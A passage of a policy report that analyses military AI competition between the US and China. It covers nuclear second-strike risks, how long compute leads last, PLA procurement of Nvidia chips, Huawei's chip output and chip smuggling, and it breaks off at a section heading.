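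China has its own problems adopting military AI. For about a decade, PLA newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand orders from above, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024) reviews dozens of journal articles by Chinese defence experts, who doubted that the PLA had enough good data, secure networks or sensors to make the most of AI. They also worried about how to test AI systems and how far to trust them.

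These writers have some reason to exaggerate, because a gloomy article can help win funding. Many of the articles also predate capable language models, which have made some work with messy data easier. But the writers know the PLA better than foreign analysts do, and most of the shortages they describe would remain even if China could buy all the chips it wanted.

Some Chinese experts see AI as a way to make up for the weaknesses of PLA officers. Bresnick wrote in his comments on the 2024 memorandum that the American military delegates decisions to junior commanders, while the PLA makes them centrally and may struggle to make them fast enough in battle. Automating decisions might solve this problem, in which case the PLA would gain more from decision software than a force that already decides quickly. It would also depend dangerously on software that few of its officers could correct.

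### How rivals would respond

An enemy can also react. According to the intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment, both sides in Ukraine have developed new measures and countermeasures within weeks. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* examines this problem more broadly, covering the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, central and local command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. AI can help both sides in each. For example, it can pick out a missile launcher in thousands of images, but it can also help the launcher's owner design decoys and false radio signals.

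A decisive advantage is hardest to achieve against a country with nuclear weapons. Even if its conventional forces are losing, that country can threaten to destroy its enemy's cities, as long as some of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. To remove the threat, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the weapons, disable the system that orders their launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

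The first of these needs extraordinary reliability. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is that figure multiplied by itself 100 times:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
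| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Real attacks would not be independent of one another. A new decoy that fooled the attacker's software once might fool it everywhere, and the attacker could not test for this in advance. A leader might still take the risk if they expected to lose a war anyway and thought missile defences could stop the few missiles that survived.

Submarines are harder to find than launchers on land. Aircraft can detect one by the slight distortion its steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. That distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be eight times as sensitive to work from twice as far away. AI can help separate the signal from background noise. It might also help scientists discover better superconductors, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors more practical at sea.

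Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. This is a thought experiment, and the tenfold figure is a demanding assumption. If AI did half of the research work ten times as fast, but building sensors and testing them at sea took as long as before, the whole programme would speed up by a factor of:

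1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8

If AI takes over half the work of developing a navy's ocean sensors, it can at most double the pace of the programme, however fast it is. To speed up the programme tenfold, AI would have to take over at least 90 per cent of the work, including most of the engineering and testing as well as the science. The navy would then still have to install the sensors across an ocean.

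Scholars disagree about how safe nuclear arsenals are from attack. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate missiles and better sensors had already made many arsenals more vulnerable than people assume. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI could make a disarming attack reliable enough for any leader to risk, but think fear of such an attack could itself be dangerous.

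US intelligence agencies think Chinese officials probably worry that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would make the United States more willing to use force. The agencies also expect the number of missiles that could hit the United States to grow from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they expect rivals to add cheap, expendable weapons to strain American defences. A country can respond to a better shield by building more missiles, even without advanced AI. It could also order its forces to launch as soon as they detect an attack, which would protect deterrence but make an accidental war more likely.

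Rival powers might attack an AI project before it produced any weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project that was approaching superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also want governments to track AI chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states.

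Pruet and colleagues reach a similar result with a simple model of two countries. The country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but it has a strong reason to strike first if they arrive abruptly and would be decisive. Pursuing a decisive advantage therefore becomes more dangerous as governments become more convinced that AI can provide one.

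Sabotage can deter only if each side can see the other's progress and stop it, and neither is certain. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that important research could take place in a data centre with few outward signs. A country could also spread its training across many sites or bury them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue persuasively that rivals would try to respond, but it is less clear that the rivals would notice in time.

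### How long a lead lasts

A lead in compute is easier to understand as a lead in time. Better methods multiply the effect of each chip, so developers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If both countries know the same methods and improve at the same rate, then:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

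Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year up to 2024. If efficiency also doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8 times a year, effective compute grows about 12.7 times a year. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about 11 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be about 22 months behind. If the country with a tenth could get no more chips, it would need about 27 months of efficiency gains to reach the leader's present position, and the leader would move further ahead in that time.

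These figures are rough, but they show how a huge advantage in chips can coexist with a small gap between models. The seven-month gap between open-weight and closed models in AISI's hacking test is one example, since most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The follower can also copy the leader through distillation, in which a developer puts a very large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models performed close to the frontier, and that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for action against distillation, so its estimate of how much progress came from it deserves some caution, but distillation clearly shortens leads.

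The formula could also underestimate the lag. It assumes that new methods reach the follower immediately, but the leading companies now keep many of theirs secret. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues found that the biggest gains in efficiency since 2012 came from methods that help most at very large scale, so a developer with few chips would benefit less from them.

CSIS argues that China's ability to keep up depends on how many chips it can gather in one place for a single laboratory, not on its national total. By its account, OpenAI needed about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4, and China could already match the clusters of 100,000 that American companies built later. CSIS expects matching American clusters to become much harder by 2030, when one leading model may take millions of chips. Pruet and colleagues suggest a related measure, compute mobilisation latency, which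 is the time a government would need to turn the country's computers to a national purpose in an emergency. A state with fewer chips that could mobilise them faster might have more of them working for its military in the first week of a war.

The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI can speed up AI research. Suppose the leader is 11 months ahead when its models make its own research three times as fast, while the follower's research continues at the old pace. A year later the leader has made three years of progress and the follower one, so the gap has grown to nearly three years. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two widely read essays, forecast this kind of runaway lead. More compute would help sustain it, because the automated researchers and their experiments all need chips. But the follower would soon have good automated researchers too, and it could steal or distil the leader's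 models. The leader would also have to use its lead in models to build weapons before the follower caught up.

The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. It took four years, with help from spies. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin during those four years despite the American monopoly. The monopoly gave the United States limited leverage because American leaders did not want another world war, they had few bombs at first, and Soviet armies could have overrun much of Europe in response to an attack.

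China may also have goals other than building the best model. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, shortages and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. If cheap models that run everywhere prove more useful to an army than the best model, a lead at the frontier would matter less than it seems.

### The record of past forecasts

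Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. Pruet and colleagues recall that AlphaGo mastered the board game Go in 2016, far earlier than many knowledgeable people had thought possible. In 2021, forecasters recruited by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best model would score about 13 per cent on a set of difficult mathematics problems a year later, but it scored 50 per cent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the chance at about 9 per cent, and people with excellent forecasting records put it at about 2 per cent. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

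When forecasts about compute have been wrong, they have underestimated its growth. CSET wrote in its article on the researcher survey that growth in the largest models' computing needs was slowing, but the clusters that companies used for training then grew several times over. Buchanan had expected growth to continue, and so far he has been right about what drives AI progress.

That record is a good reason to take forecasts of very capable AI seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of what such AI would do in a war. Mathematics tests have fixed questions and scores, so anyone can extrapolate from past results. This is harder for war because wars between advanced militaries are rare, the results depend on what both sides do, and much of the evidence stays secret for years.

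The military forecasts that do exist have a poor record, and have both overestimated and underestimated new technology. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through", but within a few years radar and fast fighters made that much harder. In the 1990s Admiral William Owens expected new sensors and networks to let American commanders see almost everything on a battlefield 200 miles wide. The United States then spent years in Iraq fighting insurgents it struggled to find. Few planners, however, foresaw how much cheap drones would change the war in Ukraine.

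Some people rejected the idea of a decisive advantage because they expected slow progress in AI, and they were wrong about the pace. Others rejected it because armies adopt new technology slowly, enemies adapt and nuclear weapons deter attacks. The war with Iran did not test the second view, because Iran had neither nuclear weapons nor comparable AI.

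## What is known about the Chinese military's use of American chips?

Most of what outsiders know about the PLA's use of American chips comes from notices that Chinese military units post online, asking companies to bid for contracts. Probasco and colleagues think the units post them online partly to reach commercial firms that have never worked for the armed forces. In hundreds of these notices, the unit names the Nvidia chip it wants. The notices give much less information about how many chips the PLA has or what it does with them.

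### Purchases before the controls

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) searched 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, when companies could still legally sell most American AI chips to China. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, a category that included GPUs and some more specialised processors. American companies, including Nvidia and Intel, had designed nearly all of the 97. CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei.

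Ninety-seven chips would fill about a dozen servers. The PLA may well have bought more, because the researchers could count only the purchases it had published. CSET called the result a "limited view".

CSET's findings about the export rules have held up better than its count of the chips. Probably none of the chips needed an export licence from any government. The PLA bought them through seven Chinese suppliers, none of which was on an American restricted list. It also bought finished AI systems from Chinese universities and companies that used American chips. CSET compared pursuing the suppliers one by one to "whack-a-mole". It recommended that the United States work with allies to limit exports based on chips' technical features, and warned that an embargo on all chip exports to China could ruin the American industry. BIS adopted limits based on performance later that year.

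### The WireScreen study

WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (June 2026) summarises a much larger study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, and the study's author, John Costello, is a former White House cyber official. More than 540 of the records list a specific model of accelerator, a chip for AI or similar heavy computation. Four Nvidia chips account for well over half of those records.

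| Chip | Records | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| A800 | 70 | Legal for about a year, restricted since October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | Restricted since October 2023 |

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market as versions of the A100 and H100 that stayed within the 2022 limits. The table counts records, each of which can cover a single chip or hundreds, and a record is not necessarily a violation. The A100 came out in 2020, so some requests for it may predate the controls, and the 70 A800 records come from the year when Nvidia could sell that chip to most Chinese customers. The H100 records are better evidence that demand continued after the controls began, because Nvidia started shipping the H100 at about the time BIS restricted it.

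The largest buyer of American chips among the Chinese military's service branches was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyber warfare and reconnaissance. Other buyers included the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, and the Air Force. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) reports that some of the units that bought chips work on simulations of nuclear explosions or plan war games.

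The biggest contract in the study was from the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. It ordered a cluster of 474 nodes from Digital China, a distributor listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange, for 396 million yuan (about $55 million). A node is one computer in a cluster, and it may contain eight AI chips or none. With eight in every node, the cluster would have about 3,800. The price of about 835,000 yuan per node suggests that it has far fewer of the best chips. Another Chinese university paid 437,000 yuan for each of two H200s in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

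The clearest evidence of what the chips are for comes from a cyber unit in Beijing. In January 2024 it asked for four servers with A100 chips and specified that they had to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. Computers usually store passwords in a scrambled form called a hash. Hashcat guesses a password, scrambles the guess in the same way and checks whether the result matches the stored hash. GPUs like the A100 are good at this because they can test a huge number of guesses at once.

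An ordinary keyboard allows about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ different eight-character passwords. If each server held eight A100s and each chip tested 100 billion guesses per second, a realistic speed for an old Windows password format, the four servers could try them all in about 35 minutes. Trying every twelve-character password would take more than 5,000 years, and newer formats make guessing much slower. This kind of guessing doesn't require AI, although Costello thinks the unit might also have wanted to train a hacking system.

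In 2023 another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s together with security equipment from four American companies, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range to practise attacks on the kind of network it would meet abroad. The same equipment would also be useful for studying defences, and the purchases alone don't show which purpose the unit had in mind.

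The PLA also rents computing power. Its Joint Logistics Support Force signed a framework contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) with Paratera, a Chinese company that sells time on other people's computers. The chips stay in a civilian data centre, and the military sends its jobs over a network. This leaves no shipment to the military for customs officers to intercept, and civilian customers could use the same chips before or after the military does.

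In January 2026 the cybersecurity school of Northwestern Polytechnical University, the same university that bought the two H200s, agreed to pay about 441,700 yuan to rent a server with eight H200s for seven months, or about 11 yuan per chip-hour. At this price, the logistics force could rent about 200 H200s for a year with its 20 million yuan. That is about enough computing for a 70-billion-parameter model to process the transcripts of 4 million hours of speech every day.

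WireScreen found 374 companies involved in the trade, from large national firms to businesses with one employee. Some companies switched from food trading to GPU distribution in a single day. Some military units asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, so that on paper they were buying a Chinese computer. WireScreen does not allege that Nvidia knew about any of this.

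The export controls disrupted some of the Chinese military's purchases. After the 2022 and 2023 rules, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases and had to advertise them again in another form. Costello told The New York Times that the military lowered some technical requirements, found new kinds of supplier and took about a year to adapt.

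### Requests for chips and for Chinese models

In April 2026, as a congressional committee prepared to discuss new export bills, CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick published further evidence from PLA notices. Their paper, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describes two ways American computing power reaches the PLA. PLA units request American chips directly, and they request Chinese AI models trained on American chips.

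Direct requests for American compute were more common. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures, the patterns that radar and heat sensors use to recognise an object such as an aircraft. Knowing these patterns helps engineers hide their own aircraft and identify an enemy's. The laboratory wanted to use the language models DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B for this work.

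Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, about nine times what the larger of these models needs, so the laboratory could run several copies or adapt one to its own data. But the chips would need more than 30 years to train the earlier example's 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, assuming they ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

Two other requests were less specific, and both were for modest amounts of computing. In July 2025 a unit sought a server with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which could describe many kinds of work. A year earlier another unit had sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide V100 or A100 chips. A core is one of the processing units inside a CPU, and nine servers with 128 cores each would supply that many core-hours in about a year.

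The requests for models cover more military tasks. In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice called for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions that could work with DeepSeek and other large models. Another request was for a model to help with propaganda and "psychological attack".

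McFaul and Bresnick argue that slowing China's leading AI companies would slow the PLA too. The first step of that argument is sound, since those companies did rely on American hardware. Epoch AI studied 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90 per cent were trained on Western chips, according to The Wire China, a business magazine.

It is harder to say how much of a PLA system's ability comes from American chips that stricter controls would have kept out of China. Developers trained some of the Chinese models on chips that Nvidia could legally sell at the time. The laboratory that requested DeepSeek-70B may have meant DeepSeek's best-known model of that size, an adapted version of Llama, which the American company Meta trained and published for anyone to download. If so, a complete ban on chip sales to China would not have prevented most of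 the training behind it. Some Chinese companies are also changing suppliers. Zhipu reportedly trains language models on Huawei chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to use more Chinese chips for inference.

### From a notice to a working chip

WireScreen's records show that suppliers agreed to deliver chips, but not whether the suppliers then obtained and delivered them. Costello told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military, which is more than the records can support. The Wire China, writing about the same study, says the records do not indicate whether restricted items ever reached the military.

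In 2022 a company called Sitonholy won a contract worth 780,000 yuan to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. Sitonholy was then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, the chipmaker's highest rank of reseller. No record shows whether it delivered the accelerators. In 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. The department did not tie its decision to this contract, but the sanction makes delivery more likely.

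The counts can also be too high. If a purchase fails and the unit advertises it again, the same need may be counted twice. A Chinese chip might satisfy some notices, because they specify a chip's performance instead of its name or use an Nvidia chip as the standard that a product must match. Even a completed sale may not have broken the controls. When Reuters examined purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes in 2024, it could not determine whether the sellers had used stock from before the restrictions, according to the South China Morning Post.

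Published purchasing records can also understate the military's use of American chips. They omit secret purchases, which are presumably the most important ones, and some conceal the buyer's name. A Chinese-branded server may contain American chips that the paperwork doesn't mention, and a rental contract may not specify which chips will be used.

Records of completed purchases are stronger evidence, but most of the public ones involve universities. Tom's Hardware, citing a Reuters investigation, reported that Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, and that Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026. A Reuters review of 26 records from 2026 found that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought two H200s. All three belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities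 with close ties to the defence industry.

These universities also do a lot of civilian work. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its two H200s for its management school. A Beihang graduate who now teaches in the United States told The Wire China that military contracts were a small part of what the university did, and that most of his classmates just wanted good jobs. But about a quarter of Beihang's employed graduates went to defence contractors in 2019. Not every military buyer wants the chips for weapons. Reuters found that the PLA's Air Force Medical University invited bids in August 2025 for eight H200s to support medical AI and the monitoring of biological threats.

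Nobody outside China knows how many American chips the PLA uses, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents do not let them assess the scale. As a rough illustration, if each of WireScreen's 540 records were for one server with eight A100s, they would add up to about 4,300 chips, though the true number could easily be several times higher or lower. Those 4,300 chips would have the combined 16-bit speed of roughly 1,400 H200s. If they were all in one place and ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could train the 70-billion-parameter model in between four and five months. But the requests came from many separate units over seven years, and chips scattered that widely would be useful for running models, processing intelligence and doing simulations, but of little use for training a large model.

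### Nvidia's reply

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build its military. After the WireScreen study, Nvidia said that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and called the idea that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" silly. Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them.

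There is good evidence that the PLA wants to use Chinese chips. Many notices in CSET's collection require domestic technology, and Chinese regulations encourage the military to buy it. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) describes a private company, Shanxi 100 Trust, that won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. Its computers use Huawei processors and AI chips, and it advertises their Chinese components. The company has won defence contracts for AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan. PLA researchers also praise DeepSeek's models because they run well on weaker chips such as Huawei's.

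Reuters independently checked procurement notices and patents and found that organisations affiliated with the PLA were seeking and using Huawei chips, although it could not verify every tender that the Jamestown Foundation had seen (Taipei Times, 2025). This is a change from 2020, when CSET could not find any orders for high-end Chinese AI chips.

Nvidia's argument about numbers is weaker. Its spokesman pointed out that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. That comparison makes sense for a company training a leading model, but it has little relevance to cracking passwords on four servers or modelling radar signatures on sixteen chips. The figure of "a few dozen" is also hard to reconcile with more than 300 records naming Nvidia's A100, H100 and their Chinese versions, unless nearly all of those purchases failed.

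Whether China has chips "to spare" depends on what the chips can do and who else wants them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected Huawei to make millions of chips in 2026, far more than the military tasks in the public notices would require. But AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trailed those of Nvidia and AMD. The commission called the resulting gap in compute "substantial". It also found that China was behind on software, where Nvidia's main advantage is CUDA, the programming system that many AI developers and scientists use. A laboratory with years of CUDA code would have to rewrite much of it to move to Huawei's chips, however many Huawei could supply.

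According to The New York Times, it is unclear whether some military organisations wanted Nvidia chips to take them apart, either to copy them or to look for weaknesses. That motive might explain an order for a few chips, but it would hardly explain a rental contract.

The evidence supports Huang better on whether the Chinese military depends on American chips than on whether it wants them. Nobody has publicly identified a Chinese weapon or command system that would stop working without American chips, and a cautious military would avoid building one around a supplier that Washington can cut off. But PLA units kept requesting the chips by name through 2025. A laboratory that requests H100s despite their price, the rules favouring Chinese products and the difficulty of finding a supplier presumably expects them to do some tasks better than the Chinese chips it can get.

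## Would denying chips hold back the Chinese military?

A military can adapt someone else's model with a tiny fraction of the compute that went into training it. Suppose the PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to train DeepSeek-70B further on a billion tokens of its own material, roughly the text of 7,500 books. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

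An H100 has the same 16-bit speed as an H200, so sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of peak would finish in about 18 hours. Memory would be tighter, because the standard training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in total, and the sixteen chips have 1,280. Methods that leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small added set need far less memory.

The same sixteen chips would be far too few to train a frontier model from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take the sixteen chips about 2,500 years, compared with about five months for a company with 100,000 H100s.

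Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, and no government can reliably stop shipments that small. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, at about $30,000 each. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. One buyer, a state telecommunications institute, awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University, which has supplied a design institute owned by China's state naval shipbuilder, sought two A800s and ten gaming cards. It said it wanted them to operate a container terminal remotely.

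The controls are therefore unlikely to stop the PLA from getting a few dozen chips. They could hold it back much only by limiting the civilian laboratories whose models it adopts, since those laboratories need tens of thousands of chips. That would work only if the controls left the laboratories noticeably short of compute, the shortage made their models worse, and the PLA had no equally good model to use instead.

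### China's compute gap

Huawei is the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects Huawei's chip output in 2026 to provide 1 to 2 per cent as much computing power as American production. According to the underlying figures, which Feith gave the Senate, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and American companies the equivalent of 6.89 million.

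Huawei makes fewer chips than its American competitors, and each one is weaker. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and published company plans imply that they will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Chip counts therefore overstate China's computing capacity. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026. He estimates that these would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity its American competitors would produce.

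Huawei has since moved faster than some of these forecasts assumed. IFP expected no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei said it would launch the 960DT, one of two versions of its next chip, in the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that the training version will arrive three quarters early, but that Huawei admits it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

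Besides Huawei's chips, China's laboratories still have Nvidia chips that they bought legally, as well as smuggled ones and others that they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the total in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. One analyst got about 2.7 million by adding up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and rented Western chips. Another got 2.8 million by estimating how much computing China's AI companies needed. The analysts did not share their numbers beforehand, but the second admits to a good deal of guesswork and says both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

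Washington's decision in January 2026 to consider H200 sales to China could have greatly increased the country's computing power. The rule caps these sales at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that this would allow about 890,000 chips, raising China's processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline.

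That percentage is measured against a baseline smaller than China's total compute. If 890,000 H200s are two and a half times the baseline, the baseline is about 356,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the top of IFP's range for Huawei's output in one year. The same chips would add about a third to ChinaTalk's total, which would still be a very large addition, especially if a few companies got most of them. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek level with Colossus 2, xAI's largest data centre, as it stood in March 2026.

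The table converts these estimates to H100-equivalents and shows how long each group of chips would take to train a model on the scale of Grok 4.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA laboratory's request | 16 | 2,500 years |
| Huawei's output in 2026 (IFP) | 157,000 to 404,000 | 5 to 13 weeks |
| H200s allowed under the cap (IAPS) | 890,000 | 16 days |
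| All of China's compute (ChinaTalk) | 2.7 million | 5 days |
| American production in 2026 (IFP) | 17 million | 20 hours |

The times assume that all the chips work on one job at 40 per cent of peak. Nobody could arrange that for a whole country's chips, and Huawei's might not reach 40 per cent. Even so, the second row supports CSIS's argument that concentration matters more than national totals. If the government gave one laboratory all the chips Huawei makes in a year, the laboratory could probably train a model that would have been at the frontier in 2025. That would leave none of those chips for anyone else, and American companies would by then be training larger models.

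Few of the permitted H200s seem to have arrived. Feith said in June that China had received none as of April, and Bresnick wrote the same month that Beijing had not approved the imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter. If these were all H200s at around $27,000 each, there would be roughly 90,000 of them, or a tenth of the maximum.

### Shortages and close rivals

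Chinese companies complain of chip shortages. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also publicly described access to chips as a major constraint, according to Feith. These companies may gain from complaining, because it strengthens their case to Beijing for permission to import chips and gives them an excuse for falling behind. But they have spent heavily on renting chips abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if they had enough at home.

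Some of the gap between Chinese and American AI laboratories would exist even without export controls. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese laboratories are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Despite the shortage, the best Chinese models remain close to the American frontier. Brookings puts them several months or more behind. DW reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks with far less computing power. By late November the outlook for China was somewhat worse, and Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months under pressure from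 export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The gap has been small in hacking too. The House Homeland Security Committee reported that an American developer had tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, in September 2026. The model could build complete attacks at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concluded that no one could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind. Five months is only slightly less than six, but a month can matter when models improve so quickly.

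These lags are much shorter than the difference in chip production would suggest. With effective compute growing 12.7 times a year, a developer with 1 or 2 per cent of the leader's compute should be 18 to 22 months behind. A lag of seven months, such as AISI found between open-weight and closed models on one hacking test, fits a developer with nearly a quarter of the leader's compute:

12.7^(7/12) ≈ 4.4

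To some extent, Chinese laboratories both have more compute than Huawei can supply and have found ways to need less.

A lag of this size would hurt the PLA more in some tasks than in others. An army that takes two years to connect a decision-support system to its sensors will lose little if the system's model is nine months older. Hacking is more sensitive to a lag, because an older model may fail every attempt at a task that a slightly newer one can complete, as happened in AISI's hardest test.

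### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. If that estimate is right, a large number of chips have evaded the controls, but China would still have far less compute than it could have bought on an open market.

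The lower end of the range has the best support. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, and the higher estimates add an allowance for undetected smuggling. Even the lower figure is partly unproven, because indictments are accusations. In the largest case, federal prosecutors in March 2026 accused a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro of taking part in a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith also cites a Reuters report that Super Micro's buyers included two universities with close ties to the PLA. Courts have resolved some smaller cases, including one in which a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in 2025 to their part in smuggling H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million.

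Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch calls the difference consistent with smuggling, but it could have an innocent cause, since customs services often record goods differently when they pass through a third place such as Hong Kong. The servers also may not have contained restricted chips.

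C4ADS took a narrower approach and looked for individual shipments. It identified 50 that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At $30,000 per chip, that is fewer than 450 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and Epoch's estimate can be roughly right only if they do. The C4ADS records are much better evidence of the routes chips take than of the number shipped.

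There is no longer any dispute that some smuggling takes place. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had obeyed the export rules.

### The Megaspeed case

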